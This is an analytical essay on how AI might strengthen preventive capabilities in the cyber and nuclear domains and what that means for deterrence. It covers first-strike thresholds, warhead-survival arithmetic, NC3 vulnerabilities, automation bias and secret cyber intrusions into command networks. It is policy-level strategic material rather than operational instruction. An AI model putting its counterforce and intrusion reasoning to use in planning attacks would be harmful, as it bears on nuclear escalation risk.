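# AI-enhanced preventive capabilities in the cyber and nuclear domains and their effect on deterrence

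## What preventive capabilities are and what stability means

A preventive capability is any means of stopping an attack, or limiting its harm, before the attack succeeds, from a software patch to a strike that destroys a missile on the ground. Governments build such capabilities against nuclear attacks and against cyber attacks, in which an intruder uses computer code to spy on, alter or disable someone else's systems. Artificial intelligence (AI), which here mostly means software that learns patterns from data, may make many of these capabilities faster or more accurate. This could make states safer, but it could also weaken deterrence, because nuclear-armed states deter one another by being able to retaliate, and some preventive capabilities reduce a rival's ability to do so.

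### Deterrence and the ability to strike second

Deterrence means keeping people from doing something they might otherwise want to do. *What Deters and Why* (Mazarr, Chan and colleagues, 2018), a study for the US Army, distinguishes two methods. Deterrence by punishment means threatening the attacker with later penalties, which need not be related to the place or object of the attack. Deterrence by denial means persuading the attacker that the attack will fail. In *Traditional Deterrence, Contemporary Insecurity*, Swan compares denial to securing a car. Fitting a theft-prevention device and leaving nothing valuable inside threatens nobody, but most thieves will try another car.

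Some theorists think denial is more persuasive than punishment. An opponent can see defences that are already in place, but has to guess at the other side's intentions to judge how likely punishment is, a point that Mazarr and colleagues take from the strategist Glenn Snyder. In practice most states use both, but nuclear-armed states rely heavily on punishment because a single warhead that gets past the defences can destroy a city.

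Punishment deters only if the means of punishing survive the attack. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, Wohlstetter (1958) rejected the belief that owning nuclear weapons deters automatically. He wrote, "To deter an attack means being able to strike back in spite of it" (quoted in The Defense Post, 2024). Strategists call the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack a second-strike capability. States secure it largely by making weapons hard to find. Mobile launchers, which are vehicles that carry and fire missiles, survive by moving and hiding. Ballistic-missile submarines, which carry long-range nuclear missiles, survive by staying undetected. According to Acton (2013) in *Reclaiming Strategic Stability*, every nuclear-armed state at the time had at least one of the two.

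Counterforce means attacks on an opponent's nuclear weapons and on the systems that control them. Its usual purpose is damage limitation, which means reducing the harm those weapons could do by destroying them before launch or intercepting them in flight.

The word "preventive" also describes a type of attack, which differs from a pre-emptive one. A government makes a pre-emptive attack because it believes the other side is about to strike. Israel's attack on Egypt in June 1967 is the standard example. A preventive attack aims to stop a rival from becoming more dangerous later, as when Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, years before Iraq could have built a bomb. The 2002 US National Security Strategy used "preemptive" for both. Most preventive capabilities involve neither type of attack.

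### Four kinds of preventive capability

It helps to sort the capabilities by what they do.

| What it does | Cyber example | Nuclear example |
|---|---|---|
| Protects one's own networks and forces | Repairing a software flaw before an intruder uses it | Sending mobile launchers out of their bases to hide |
| Warns of attack | Monitoring a network for signs of intrusion | Satellites and radars that detect missile launches |
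| Intercepts weapons in flight | No close equivalent | An interceptor that destroys an incoming warhead |
| Disables an opponent's weapons or nuclear programme beforehand | Breaking into an attacker's servers and shutting them down | Destroying missiles on their launchers, or bombing a reactor |

The cyber column has an empty cell because hostile code has no long flight during which a separate weapon could intercept it. A filter at the edge of a network can block the code as it arrives, but that counts as protection. The two columns overlap in the last row because malicious code can also damage a nuclear programme.

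AI could help protect software by searching it for flaws faster than human analysts do. The most valuable finds are zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws unknown to those who could repair them. In the nuclear domain, an essay from the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US Military Academy, suggests protecting missile submarines with underwater drones that imitate their behaviour and draw searchers away.

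Warning depends on recognising patterns, which much of current AI does well. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, reasons that quicker detection of a launch could give a leader more time to think. But he notes that the world has no large record of nuclear attacks to learn from, so developers would have to train such a system on simulated data. Its users might then trust it too much. This tendency to accept a machine's output over one's own judgement or other evidence is called automation bias, and it has led a driver to follow a navigation app off a bridge.

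AI could help missile defenses tell warheads from decoys in the few minutes available. It could also help an attacker disable weapons before launch. Horowitz describes algorithms that combine data from drones and other sensors quickly enough to track mobile launchers in near real time. He doubts that tracking launchers would be enough to destroy them, because the attacker must also send the location to a weapon and hit the launcher before it moves.

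### What stability means

Acton complains that governments constantly invoke "strategic stability" but rarely define it. He cites the US arms-control official Edward Warner, who found people using the phrase to mean anything from the absence of reasons to use nuclear weapons first to a generally peaceful world. The term is more useful here in a narrow sense, covering both first-strike stability and arms-race stability.

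First-strike stability exists when neither side sees an advantage in striking first, even in a crisis. A speaker at the American Physical Society's March 2017 meeting used the old example of an armed householder who surprises an armed burglar. Both would be content for the burglar to leave. But each knows that the other may shoot out of fear, and knows that the other knows this too, so either may fire first. Thomas Schelling, the economist who worked out this logic around 1960, called it the "reciprocal fear of surprise attack". If neither person could stop the other from shooting back, firing first would gain nothing. A secure second-strike capability creates this condition between states.

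Many writers use "crisis stability" to mean first-strike stability. Acton distinguishes the two because first-strike stability, as he uses the term, depends on technical facts such as missile accuracy and silo hardness. A crisis can also go wrong for other reasons, such as panic, bad advice and poor communication.

Arms-race stability exists when neither side feels driven to enlarge or change its forces in response to the other's. A seated concert audience is stable in a similar way. If the front row stands up, the row behind must stand too, and soon everyone is standing with no better view than before.

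On Acton's account, these two kinds of instability have a common root and differ mainly in how long the response takes. A state that fears for its nuclear forces can fire them within minutes. Over hours or days it can raise their alert level, as the United States did at five bomber bases in August 1978 after two Soviet missile submarines came unusually close to the East Coast. Over months it can move existing weapons. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev learned in early 1962 that American officials had examined a first-strike plan the previous summer, and Acton treats this as part of the reason Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba. Over years a state can build new weapons, and most programmes for mobile missiles and missile submarines presumably began this way. These longer timescales matter for judging AI because a capability that provokes no crisis may still lead the other side to have a larger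 arsenal a decade later.

Inadvertent escalation is nuclear use that results from conventional or cyber operations not meant to provoke it. Entanglement, the use of the same sensors, networks or weapons for both nuclear and conventional missions, can lead to such escalation. For example, a satellite that supports missile defence in a regional war may also watch for nuclear launches. An enemy who blinds it to weaken missile defence also interferes with nuclear warning, and the satellite's owner may conclude that a nuclear attack is coming.

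Critics have long objected that wars come from political quarrels and seldom from the technical balance of weapons. Acton grants this. He claims only that if relations have already broken down, for whatever reason, nobody should feel pushed into firing by the fear that the other side will fire first. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, an essay on Schelling's thought, raises a harder objection. The United States promised to defend distant allies, including West Berlin, against larger conventional forces, and such promises meant little if Washington accepted that each side could destroy the other. Schelling himself recommended arms control in one book and the deliberate manipulation of nuclear risk in others. A government may therefore want a capability that weakens stability, and calling that capability "destabilising" describes its effect without settling whether the state is wrong to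 seek it.

### The chain from sensor to weapon

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the sensors, networks and people that warn of attack and carry orders to nuclear forces. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Primer The United States Nuclear Command Control and Communications NC3 Operations* (2026), its purpose is to let the president make well-informed nuclear decisions that can be carried out in any circumstances.

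The chain begins with sensors. Satellites detect the heat of a rising rocket, and radars later track the missile. Operators then judge whether the signal is real, and senior officers pass their assessment to the leader. If the leader orders a launch, the order carries codes that prove its origin. Crews in submarines, bombers and missile control posts check the codes before they act. Reports also have to travel back up so that the leader knows which forces are left.

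A nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) system must make authorised use possible and prevent unauthorised or accidental launches, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *NC3 Primer on Strategic Warning Decision Support and Adaptive Targeting Subsystems* (2025). These requirements can conflict, since each lock added to stop a rogue crew may jam after an attack and block an authorised launch. The US system has to keep working during and after an attack on the country. It consists of roughly 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space, according to an estimate in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025).

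Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) matters to prevention because a break anywhere in the chain can stop a state from using weapons that are undamaged. A submarine that never receives its launch order cannot retaliate, however well hidden it is. NC3 is therefore among the first things a state wants to protect and among the most attractive targets for a rival planning a counterforce strike.

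### Protecting one's own retaliation and weakening a rival's

Protecting one's own ability to retaliate affects deterrence differently from weakening a rival's. A rival has less to gain from attacking a state that hides its submarines better, but if that state learns to find the rival's submarines, the rival has reason to fear that it will lose its weapons unless it uses them early, or that it needs more of them. Most disputes about AI and deterrence are about whether a given tool protects a state's own ability to retaliate or weakens its rival's.

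Many tools can both protect a state and threaten its rivals. Interceptors placed around missile silos help those missiles survive. Interceptors that shield a whole country could also stop the few missiles a rival had left after a first strike, and Acton records that potential adversaries of the United States fear this combination of a first strike and interceptors. Software that finds flaws in code lets a state repair its own warning network or break into another state's. A system that finds missile launchers in satellite pictures can warn that a rival is preparing to attack, and it can also locate those launchers as targets.

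Wohlstetter noticed the problem before any of this technology existed. In *Another Look at the Importance of Overseas Bases*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, he writes that it is prudent to be able to blunt a badly executed attack, but warns that a force with that ability might suggest an intention to strike first unless it came with a very strong second-strike capability. This condition makes sense because a state that is sure it can retaliate has less need to strike first, so its rival can more readily believe that its defences are purely defensive.

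This problem is an example of the security dilemma, in which measures that one state takes for its own safety make another less safe. Some historical evidence supports taking it seriously. Mazarr and colleagues examined 39 cases since 1945 in which the United States tried to deter attacks on other countries, four of them in detail or through closely related histories. They concluded that aggressors seem to act from desperation about threats more often than from opportunism.

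 Those cases concern conventional attacks, so they bear on nuclear crises only by analogy.

Even purely protective measures carry some risk. Mobile launchers are safer once they leave their bases, but a rival may mistake their departure for preparation to fire. Acton adds that dispersal makes an accidental or unauthorised launch more likely, especially if leaders give local commanders the authority to launch.

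It is also unclear whether AI will favour those who hide nuclear forces or those who hunt them. The Modern War Institute essay predicts that AI will help both sides, with hiders gaining better decoys, false signals and faked images, and that any lead will be short-lived and hard to measure. The essay concerns a hypothetical superintelligence and relies on historical analogy, so it gives a reason to doubt confident forecasts in either direction but does not estimate the balance between the two sides.

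### Kinds of evidence

Nobody has yet observed AI-equipped nuclear forces go through a series of crises. Horowitz says the integration of AI into the nuclear domain is "simply at too early a stage" for an empirical assessment. He expects states confident in their second-strike capability to take fewer risks with AI, but this is a prediction from theory. So any judgement has to draw on several kinds of indirect evidence.

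Theorists work out what states would have reason to do under stated assumptions. Their work can reveal a danger that nobody intended, but it cannot show that real leaders reason as the theorists assume. Cold War analysts made elaborate calculations of nuclear exchanges, but Acton observes that these included what was easy to count and left out emotion and misperception.

Engineering analysis can show which capabilities are not yet feasible. For example, if the sensors needed to watch an ocean would require batteries that do not exist, no strategy can rely on them yet. This analysis is little help in predicting what a government will believe or buy. Tests, such as trials of AI on known software flaws, produce firm numbers for a defined task, but those numbers may be a poor guide to performance against an opponent who adapts.

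Case histories record what governments did when the danger was real, but there are few of them, and historians cannot rerun events without the attack to see whether it was needed. Researchers can make that sort of comparison in wargames and experiments by changing one condition and watching how people or AI models choose, although the players know that no one will die. Systems in service show what armed forces trust enough to use. Much of their performance is secret, however, and years of quiet operation in peacetime are weak evidence of how a warning system and its operators would behave in a crisis.

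## Deterrence theory on prevention and the case for striking first

Deterrence theorists try to work out when a government that prefers peace still has reason to attack first. Their models use only simple arithmetic and leave out most of politics, but they show which preventive capabilities would tempt a government to strike and which would give it reason to wait.

### The fear of surprise attack

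In the example of the armed householder and the burglar, every round of fear appears to add a reason to shoot. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, a paper for the US research organisation RAND, Schelling (1958) used a game to examine whether this would happen to people who calculate carefully. His analysis also appears as a chapter in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980 edition).

In Schelling's model, two players can each attack or wait. If both wait, each scores 1, the best outcome for both. If only one attacks, the attacker scores 0.5 and the victim loses 0.5. If both attack, each scores 0. Schelling then adds a known chance that each player will attack anyway, through irrationality or accident. If that chance is 20% for each, a player expects 0.64 from a joint decision to wait and 0.4 from attacking, so both wait. At 80%, the expected scores are 0.04 and 0.1, so both attack. Attacking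 becomes the better choice once the chance exceeds 50%.

In this game, players who understand their situation wait as long as the danger is below the threshold for both of them, and their fear of each other's fear does not gradually push them toward attacking. If the danger passes the threshold for even one player, both attack, because the other expects the attack. A preventive capability therefore matters a great deal if it moves a threshold that a crisis might reach, and very little otherwise.

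Schelling did find ways for fear to compound. One is nervousness, since a frightened man may shoot without deciding to. Another is an imperfect warning system, which can make fear compound even between calm governments. Such a system can miss a real attack or raise a false alarm, and for a given budget, reducing missed attacks increases false alarms. A government that grows more afraid will act on weaker evidence, which makes it more likely to attack by mistake. Its rival sees the added danger and does the same. Both end up worse off than if they had left their systems less sensitive, but an agreement to do so would be hard to enforce because neither can observe how much evidence the other's commanders will require. An alarm setting inside AI software would be at least as hard to inspect.

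Better technology could reduce both kinds of error, but Schelling warns that some improvements in warning would lead governments to accept more false alarms. He is more confident that a government benefits when its rival is hard to surprise. Attacking such a rival by mistake would have worse consequences, so the government has reason to be more careful with its own alarms. He suggests that the richer side might therefore pay to improve the poorer side's warning system.

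### Telling defence from offence

In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that the severity of the security dilemma depends on whether attacking is easier than defending and whether states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. A state can protect itself without alarming others if defending is easier and its weapons are recognizably defensive. But if attacking is easier and the two kinds of weapons look alike, even peaceful states have to arm, cannot show that they are peaceful, and gain by moving first.

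The mixed cases are less dangerous. States can all be fairly safe when defending is easier than attacking, even though they alarm one another because offensive and defensive weapons look alike. When attacking is easier but the weapons look different, neighbours get some warning of a state's intentions from the weapons it buys.

Nuclear weapons are harder to classify as offensive or defensive, because the threat of retaliation provides the protection that defences provide elsewhere. For this reason Schelling calls a weapon "profoundly defensive" if it can hurt only people and cannot damage the other side's striking force, since its owner gains nothing by firing first. A missile accurate enough to destroy other missiles in their silos does give its owner an advantage in firing first. A shield over a whole country may do the same, although the shield itself harms nobody.

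AI makes it harder to answer Jervis's second question, whether offensive and defensive weapons can be told apart. A foreign observer can count interceptors and infer from their location whether they protect missile silos or cities. The observer can't make a similar inference about software that analyses satellite images, since it can serve both warning and targeting. Zatsepina (2026), in *Waltzing into uncertainty*, argues that the pursuit of military AI is already sharpening the security dilemma, since each power fears falling behind. Her study is conceptual and draws on Russian doctrine and official statements, and she makes no claim about how far Russia has put AI into its nuclear forces.

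### The threshold for striking first

Under Schelling's general rule, a government weighs two possible mistakes: attacking a rival who would have held back, and not attacking a rival who then strikes. The worse the first mistake is compared with the second, the surer the government must be that an attack is coming before it has reason to strike first.

In a simple model, a state loses D1 if it strikes first and D2 if its rival does. If it waits, it expects to lose P × D2, where P is its estimate of the chance that the rival will attack. Striking first therefore looks better when P is greater than D1/D2.

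Suppose that D2 is 100 on some scale of harm. If D1, the loss the rival could still inflict after absorbing a first strike, is 90, the threshold is 90%, and a government would have to be almost sure of an attack before striking. If better tracking of the rival's weapons and better interceptors then cut D1 to 30, the threshold falls to 30%. A government that puts the chance of attack at 50% in a crisis now has reason to strike, when before the improvement it would have waited.

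This calculation makes the strong assumptions that leaders care only about expected damage, know both losses, face the choice once, and lose nothing by waiting if no attack comes. Most real leaders would be reluctant to start a nuclear war and would hope the crisis would pass, so their thresholds are probably higher. The direction of the change is more believable than the percentages.

In the 1980s Glenn Kent and his colleagues at RAND built a method for judging nuclear forces. *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability* (Kent, DeValk and Thaler, 1988) compares how badly a state would fare if it struck first with how badly it might fare if it waited and risked an enemy first strike. It calls a situation stable if neither superpower perceives the other as motivated to strike first in a crisis. RAND's *First-Strike Stability*, a fuller account of the method, uses the same definition. A state that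 doesn't want to attack can therefore still cause instability if its forces give its rival reason to suspect that it does.

A simple index for comparing different forces multiplies the two sides' ratios of D1 to D2. A product near 1 means neither side gains by striking first, and a product near 0 means at least one side gains a great deal. The figures below are illustrative.

| Situation | First state's D1/D2 | Second state's D1/D2 | Product |
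|---|---|---|---|
| Both can retaliate strongly | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Only the first state can limit damage by striking first | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 |
| Both can limit damage by striking first | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.09 |

An index of this kind leaves out how leaders reason under stress. Davis (1989) modelled this reasoning at RAND in *Studying First-Strike Stability with Knowledge-Based Models of Human Decisionmaking*.

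### How many warheads would arrive

D1 depends mostly on how many warheads the victim can still deliver. If the attacker destroys a share p of the victim's N warheads before launch, and interceptors stop a share q of the rest, then N(1−p)(1−q) warheads arrive.

Suppose a victim has 300 warheads and the attacker's interceptors stop half of those launched. Without a first strike, 150 warheads arrive. If the attacker destroys 90% of the 300 before launch, 15 arrive. If it destroys 99%, an average of 1.5 arrive. Assuming each warhead's fate is independent of the others', the attacker would then still have a 78% chance of losing at least one target. For a 90% chance that no warheads arrived, it would have to destroy about 99.93% of them before launch.

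The same arithmetic explains why missile defence matters most after a first strike. Interceptors that cut a full attack from 300 warheads to 150 do not save the country. After a first strike that destroys 99% of the victim's warheads, the same interceptors raise the attacker's chance of escaping retaliation altogether from 5% to 22%. Real defences also have a limited number of interceptors. A hundred perfect interceptors would stop only a third of a 300-warhead attack, but they would stop all 30 warheads that survived a 90% first strike. This is why a first strike combined with even a modest missile defence raises fears.

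Independence is the most doubtful assumption. Suppose three submarines carry all 300 warheads, 100 on each, and the attacker has a 99% chance of sinking each submarine. An average of 3 warheads would survive, as before. But the attacker would now destroy everything 97% of the time, and in the other 3% it would face at least 100 warheads, about half of which would get past its interceptors. The same average of 1.5 arriving warheads can therefore involve very different risks. The formula also assumes that the victim does not fire while the attack is on its way, and that its launch orders get through.

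Strategists disagree about whether facing 15 warheads is meaningfully better than facing 150. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace described the two camps in an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast. Most academic specialists think relative numbers hardly matter unless an attacker can be confident of destroying the whole arsenal, because even a tenth of Russia's or China's warheads would still devastate the United States. Supporters of damage limitation, which has long been US government policy, see a huge difference between losing two cities and losing twenty. They also argue that a state able to limit damage can make more believable threats, which could help it deter adversaries. Winter-Levy regards how much damage is acceptable as a political question that no engineering study can settle.

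Peters (2026), in *Strategic Stability in a Three-Nuclear-Peer World*, a Heritage Foundation paper, goes further and argues that the United States should abandon mutual vulnerability. He reasons that if three countries have comparable arsenals, any two together could gain first-strike superiority over the third. He also fears that an adversary might think a carefully aimed attack on a largely undefended United States would go unanswered. He concludes that the United States needs missile defences and more strike options. His first point exposes a real gap in the two-sided models above. But in those models his remedy lowers America's D1, so an opponent would have more reason to fear an American first strike unless its own forces also became safer.

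### One-sided and mutual improvements

The second row of the table shows how one state's gain can endanger both. The first state has a threshold of 30% and the second a threshold of 90%. In a crisis, the first comes to believe there is a 40% chance of attack, which gives it reason to strike. The second understands this and becomes nearly certain it will be attacked, which takes it past its own threshold even though its weapons and losses have not changed.

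The danger grows if both states become able to destroy each other's weapons, because each then has a low threshold and knows that the other does too. Better protection for both states' forces reduces the danger. Matching improvements are therefore stabilising only if they raise D1 towards D2 on both sides.

Mutual missile defence is harder to classify. In *Strategic Defenses and the Transition to Assured Survival*, Kent and DeValk (1986) studied President Reagan's 1983 proposal for a nationwide shield. They found that the superpowers could add defences to their missile forces without creating strong incentives to strike first along the way, if those defences could themselves survive an attack. A stable transition became less likely if the defences were vulnerable, or if both sides kept building weapons able to destroy hardened targets without making their own forces safer. In *First-Strike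 Stability and Strategic Defenses*, Kent and Thaler (1990) concluded more pessimistically that a nationwide defence on either side, in competition with the other's missiles, generally erodes stability. A limited defence against accidental launches and smaller nuclear powers might be safe, but the first phase of the planned American system seemed to exceed that level.

Protecting one's own weapons raises fewer difficulties. Schelling compares defending Chicago with defending the bombers and missiles that would retaliate for it. A 50% chance of saving the city is discouraging, but a defence that guarantees the survival of a large part of the retaliatory force may be more than enough to deter the attack. Similarly, 200 bombers safe from attack may be worth as much as 2,000 with a 10% chance of survival.

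Schelling also shows why deep cuts in weapons can weaken deterrence. Suppose a state needs 100 surviving missiles to deter, and each attacking missile has a 50% chance of destroying one. An attacker needs just over 200 missiles to leave the state with fewer than 100 if it starts with 200, more than 800 if it starts with 400, and more than 2,400 if it starts with 800. Kent and his colleagues likewise found that reductions alone do little for stability and may harm it, because the type and basing of weapons matter more than their number. Better targeting would remove much of the protection that larger numbers provide. If each attacking missile had a 90% chance of success, the attacker could reduce 800 missiles to 100 with fewer than 800 of its own.

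Secure command networks help for the same reason secure weapons do, because losing NC3 can disarm a state even if its warheads survive. A state with a fragile network may let local commanders fire, or plan to launch as soon as sensors indicate an attack, and both make a mistaken launch more likely. Hermann, writing on Soviet-American crisis stability in the late 1980s, reports that specialists generally agreed stability would improve if both superpowers were confident that their forces and command systems could survive an attack.

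The Hudson Institute, a US research organisation, reproduces a Cold War argument that vulnerable American forces would both tempt the Soviet Union to attack and compel it to, since Soviet leaders would expect the Americans to fire early to avoid losing their weapons. By this reasoning, AI that repairs flaws in a state's command network or helps hide its launchers should reduce the pressure on both sides to strike first.

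### Whether AI could end second-strike capability

In the same 80,000 Hours interview, Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, name three ways a state could take away a rival's ability to retaliate: find and destroy all the rival's weapons at once, disable its NC3, or build missile defences able to stop whatever the rival fired back. They think AI could help with each but doubt it would be enough to achieve any of them.

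To disarm a nuclear-armed state in a first strike, an attacker must locate all of its submarines and mobile launchers at the same time and destroy them together with its silos. A single submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing one could make the strike fail. The defender can also respond cheaply by hanging nets over roads, building decoys or driving its launchers faster, none of which requires AI as good as the attacker's.

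Attacking NC3 may not prevent retaliation either. British missile submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which may order a launch if the commander judges that the country has been destroyed. Some command bunkers lie 700 metres underground and are hard to destroy even once located. Missile defence is at a disadvantage because decoys often cost much less than interceptors. Even a perfect missile defence would not stop a state from smuggling in a bomb or sending one by sea.

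A further difficulty for all three is that nobody can rehearse a disarming strike against the real target. Lalwani imagines an adviser telling the president that an AI system knows with complete certainty where all of China's nuclear weapons are, and asks whether the president would believe it. Under the earlier formula, if a strike is expected to destroy 99% of 300 warheads and interceptors to stop half of the rest, an average of 1.5 should arrive. If there is a one-in-ten chance that decoys have misled the system and the strike would destroy only 50%, the average rises to about 9, roughly six times as many.

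Winter-Levy and Lalwani's argument is weaker where it considers the three routes one at a time, because the routes reinforce one another. Against an arsenal of 300 warheads, a strike that destroys 90%, followed by a defence that stops 90% of the rest, leaves 3, the same number as a 99% effective strike with no defence. An attacker could therefore greatly limit damage without perfecting any single route. It would still have only about a 5% chance of escaping all retaliation, so this objection supports the case for damage limitation more than the hope of avoiding retaliation entirely.

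Their conclusion also depends on timing. Winter-Levy accepts that if a state turns AI progress into military advantage faster than its rivals adapt, it may open a temporary "window of vulnerability". He worries especially about AI that extracts more from intelligence a state already collects, because a rival might never learn of the breakthrough, whereas it could see a new network of ocean sensors or interceptors. But armed forces need time to test a new system and rewrite their plans, and leaders may choose not to use an advantage, as when the United States had nuclear weapons before the Soviet Union did and did not attack.

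Govind Pimpale, a fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, makes the opposite case. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, lists six requirements for a disarming strike. The attacker must

- prevent the victim from launching on warning,
- find and destroy its submarines,
- find and destroy its mobile launchers,
- destroy its silos,
- intercept the missiles that survive, and
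- overcome its own reluctance to use nuclear weapons.

He argues that physics never ruled these out. Meeting them all at the necessary scale simply cost too much, and AI could change that.

Pimpale's main tool is the cost-exchange ratio, which is how much one side must spend to offset each dollar the other spends. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million, so the attacker can always outbuild the defence. Kent's memoir, *Thinking About America's Defense*, describes a study he led for the Pentagon in the 1960s that reached a similar result. It concluded that the Soviet Union could overwhelm any American investment in limiting damage by enlarging its attack, and would spend less doing so. This finding helped shift US policy towards a secure second strike. Pimpale expects AI to cut the cost of developing and making military hardware tenfold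 by the mid-2030s. If only the leading state gets this saving, its interceptors might become cheaper than its rival's missiles, and the rival could no longer restore the balance by building more.

Pimpale's figures do not fully support his argument. In his illustration, the price of an interceptor falls a hundredfold, to $100,000. The tenfold fall he forecasts would bring it only to $1 million, the price of the missile. He bases the forecast on the accounts of two rocket companies, where research and administration make up about 50% to 70% of spending. If AI eliminated all of that, costs would fall by a factor of two or three, and the remaining savings would have to come from manufacturing and purchased parts. Pimpale thinks these costs would fall too, since some satellite components sell for over $100,000 but contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of hardware. He also expects larger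 savings on defence products because paperwork and security add so much to their cost. A tenfold reduction is possible on these assumptions, but the accounts alone do not show it.

*Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, a longer version of the argument, assumes that either the United States or China has a large lead in AI. In this scenario, the most feasible attack comes without warning in peacetime, when most weapons are at known locations and only a few submarines are at sea. Some weapons would survive, so the plan relies on missile defence, and Pimpale imagines about 100,000 interceptors in space. He estimates that a state with a sufficient lead would need two to five years to prepare.

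Building so much makes a surprise attack harder. A rival that watches 100,000 interceptors go into orbit has a strong reason to send its launchers out of their bases and more submarines to sea, which would spoil the peacetime attack. Pimpale suggests that the attacker might disguise weapons in orbit as something harmless, such as a data centre, but admits that espionage could expose the plan. He also expects the leader to improve its technology faster than the rival can respond. His main disagreement with Winter-Levy and Lalwani is over whether the leader could do this, which depends on how large an AI lead can grow and how long it lasts.

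All three agree that harm could begin long before anyone had the capability. A government that expects to lose its deterrent may build more warheads, disperse its launchers, delegate the authority to fire, or prepare to launch on warning. Pimpale adds that it might attack the chip supply or data centres that its rival's lead depends on. These steps could preserve the ability to retaliate, and therefore deterrence, but they could also make an accident more likely and an arms race more costly.

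### Confidence and risk-taking with AI

D1 is an estimate, and leaders who trust a machine too much will misjudge it. Suppose a government believes an AI system's estimate that it would lose 30 by striking first, when it would actually lose 90. If it puts the chance of being attacked at 40%, it will strike and lose 90, when its expected loss from waiting was 40. Horowitz bases his argument in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* on this gap between what a technology can do and what people believe it can do.

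Horowitz divides the life of a new technology into three stages. In the first, enthusiasm exceeds performance and automation bias is strongest. He cites an experiment in which people monitoring a task with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse than people without one. Those with the aid missed events it failed to report, and they followed its advice even when their training and other reliable evidence contradicted it. Horowitz considers the first stage the most dangerous for strategic stability. Officers might believe a false warning, or leaders might take risks in a crisis because they overrate their surveillance of the enemy.

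Disappointment or accidents then produce a trust gap, in which the technology improves but people trust it too little. Horowitz's historical example is the Union Army in the American Civil War, whose leading generals preferred familiar muzzle-loading guns to repeating rifles that already worked. In the nuclear domain, commanders who refuse a tool that would have given them more time to check a warning could fail to recognize a false alarm. With experience, users finally reach calibration, where their trust matches the technology's performance. AI's effect on stability can thus change over time, and pessimists and optimists may each be right about a different stage.

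The stages are a rough guide. Horowitz notes that some technologies never go through a hype cycle, that early accidents can set adoption back, and that people who know more about AI may avoid the worst errors from the start. He also thinks a little distrust could be useful, because an officer who slightly doubts a good warning system is less likely to accept its rare mistakes.

Horowitz also claims that a state confident of its second-strike capability has little reason to accept unreliable AI in exchange for speed or endurance, but one that fears losing its weapons or leaders in a sudden attack has more reason to automate. He suggests that this may explain why senior US officials have shown little enthusiasm for AI in core nuclear tasks, and why North Korea or Pakistan might be more tempted.

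Other conditions could strengthen or weaken the effect. He sees the greatest danger at a moderate pace of AI progress, when a system is impressive enough to deploy but still unsafe. Very slow progress would keep unreliable systems out of service, and very fast progress might fix them. Autocrats who distrust their own officers may welcome machines that cannot disobey. Anyone who thinks luck prevented accidental nuclear war will expect added complexity to cause more accidents.

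Russia is an awkward case for Horowitz's theory. It has a very large arsenal, much of it on submarines and mobile launchers, yet it has shown interest in nuclear weapons that travel without a crew. Horowitz attributes this interest to Russia's conventional weakness against the United States, which leads it to rely on nuclear weapons earlier in a war. That is plausible, but without a way to measure a government's confidence separately from the risks it takes, the theory can explain any behaviour after the fact. Zatsepina argues that Russian deterrence relies more on coercion and early escalation than Western deterrence does, so confidence may not produce the same restraint everywhere.

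If Horowitz is right that states automate more of their forces when they are less confident in their second strike, a state that uses AI to find its rival's weapons may cause the rival to automate more. The rival's forces would then be more likely to launch by mistake. Horowitz proposes that governments agree to keep a human in control of every launch decision, but he recognises that the states least sure of their second strike may be the least willing to sign.

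## Theory of secret cyber access, shared networks and preventive attack

A state can weaken a rival's ability to retaliate by building interceptors or by secretly breaking into the rival's command network. Either method reduces D1, the loss the state would suffer after striking first. The rival can count interceptors but may never notice an intrusion, and an undetected intrusion leaves the two governments with different beliefs about how a war would go.

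### Access that is lost once revealed

Nuclear weapons are unusual because their owners lose little by displaying them. An enemy who knows how many missiles a state has still cannot count on stopping them all. *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* (Gartzke and Lindsay, 2016) argues that this openness mattered at least as much to Cold War deterrence as the weapons' destructive power. The Soviet Union paraded missiles through Red Square and let satellites photograph its missile and submarine bases, so both superpowers could judge roughly how much they would lose in a war.

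Offensive cyber operations depend on weaknesses the defender does not know about, such as an undiscovered software flaw or a stolen password. A threat without details looks like a bluff, but the details would show the defender what to repair. Gartzke and Lindsay note that a zero-day vulnerability can sell for hundreds of thousands of dollars but is worth almost nothing once it becomes public. Cyber access can therefore help win a war but is poorly suited to deterring one.

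The cyber commitment problem is that a state might avoid a war by revealing a secret cyber advantage, but its rival cannot credibly promise not to use the information to remove that advantage. Japan faced a similar difficulty in 1941. If it had told the United States what it could do to Pearl Harbor, the Americans would have dispersed their fleet.

Suppose state A has secretly gained the ability to block most of state B's launch orders. In a crisis, both stand firm, B because it believes its weapons deter A, and A because it believes those weapons no longer work. B would have a reason to compromise if it knew about the intrusion, but it sees nothing wrong with its network, and A cannot tell B without losing the access. Gartzke and Lindsay therefore consider a hidden intrusion more dangerous than one the victim discovers. A government that finds an intruder in its command network might fire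 early for fear of losing its weapons, but it might also conclude that it is weaker than it thought and back down.

This kind of access is also hard to save for later, because an enemy whose network has been disabled will eventually repair it and shut the attacker out. Gartzke and Lindsay illustrate this with CANOPY WING, an alleged American programme described in documents that an East German intelligence officer obtained. The plans included blocking Soviet communications immediately before an attack and using computer-simulated voices to give false orders to aircraft and submarines. Gartzke and Lindsay infer that the plan was meant to accompany an attack on the weapons, because a temporary break in communications would have achieved little by itself. The evidence is second-hand and describes the planners' aims, so it does not show that the plan would have worked.

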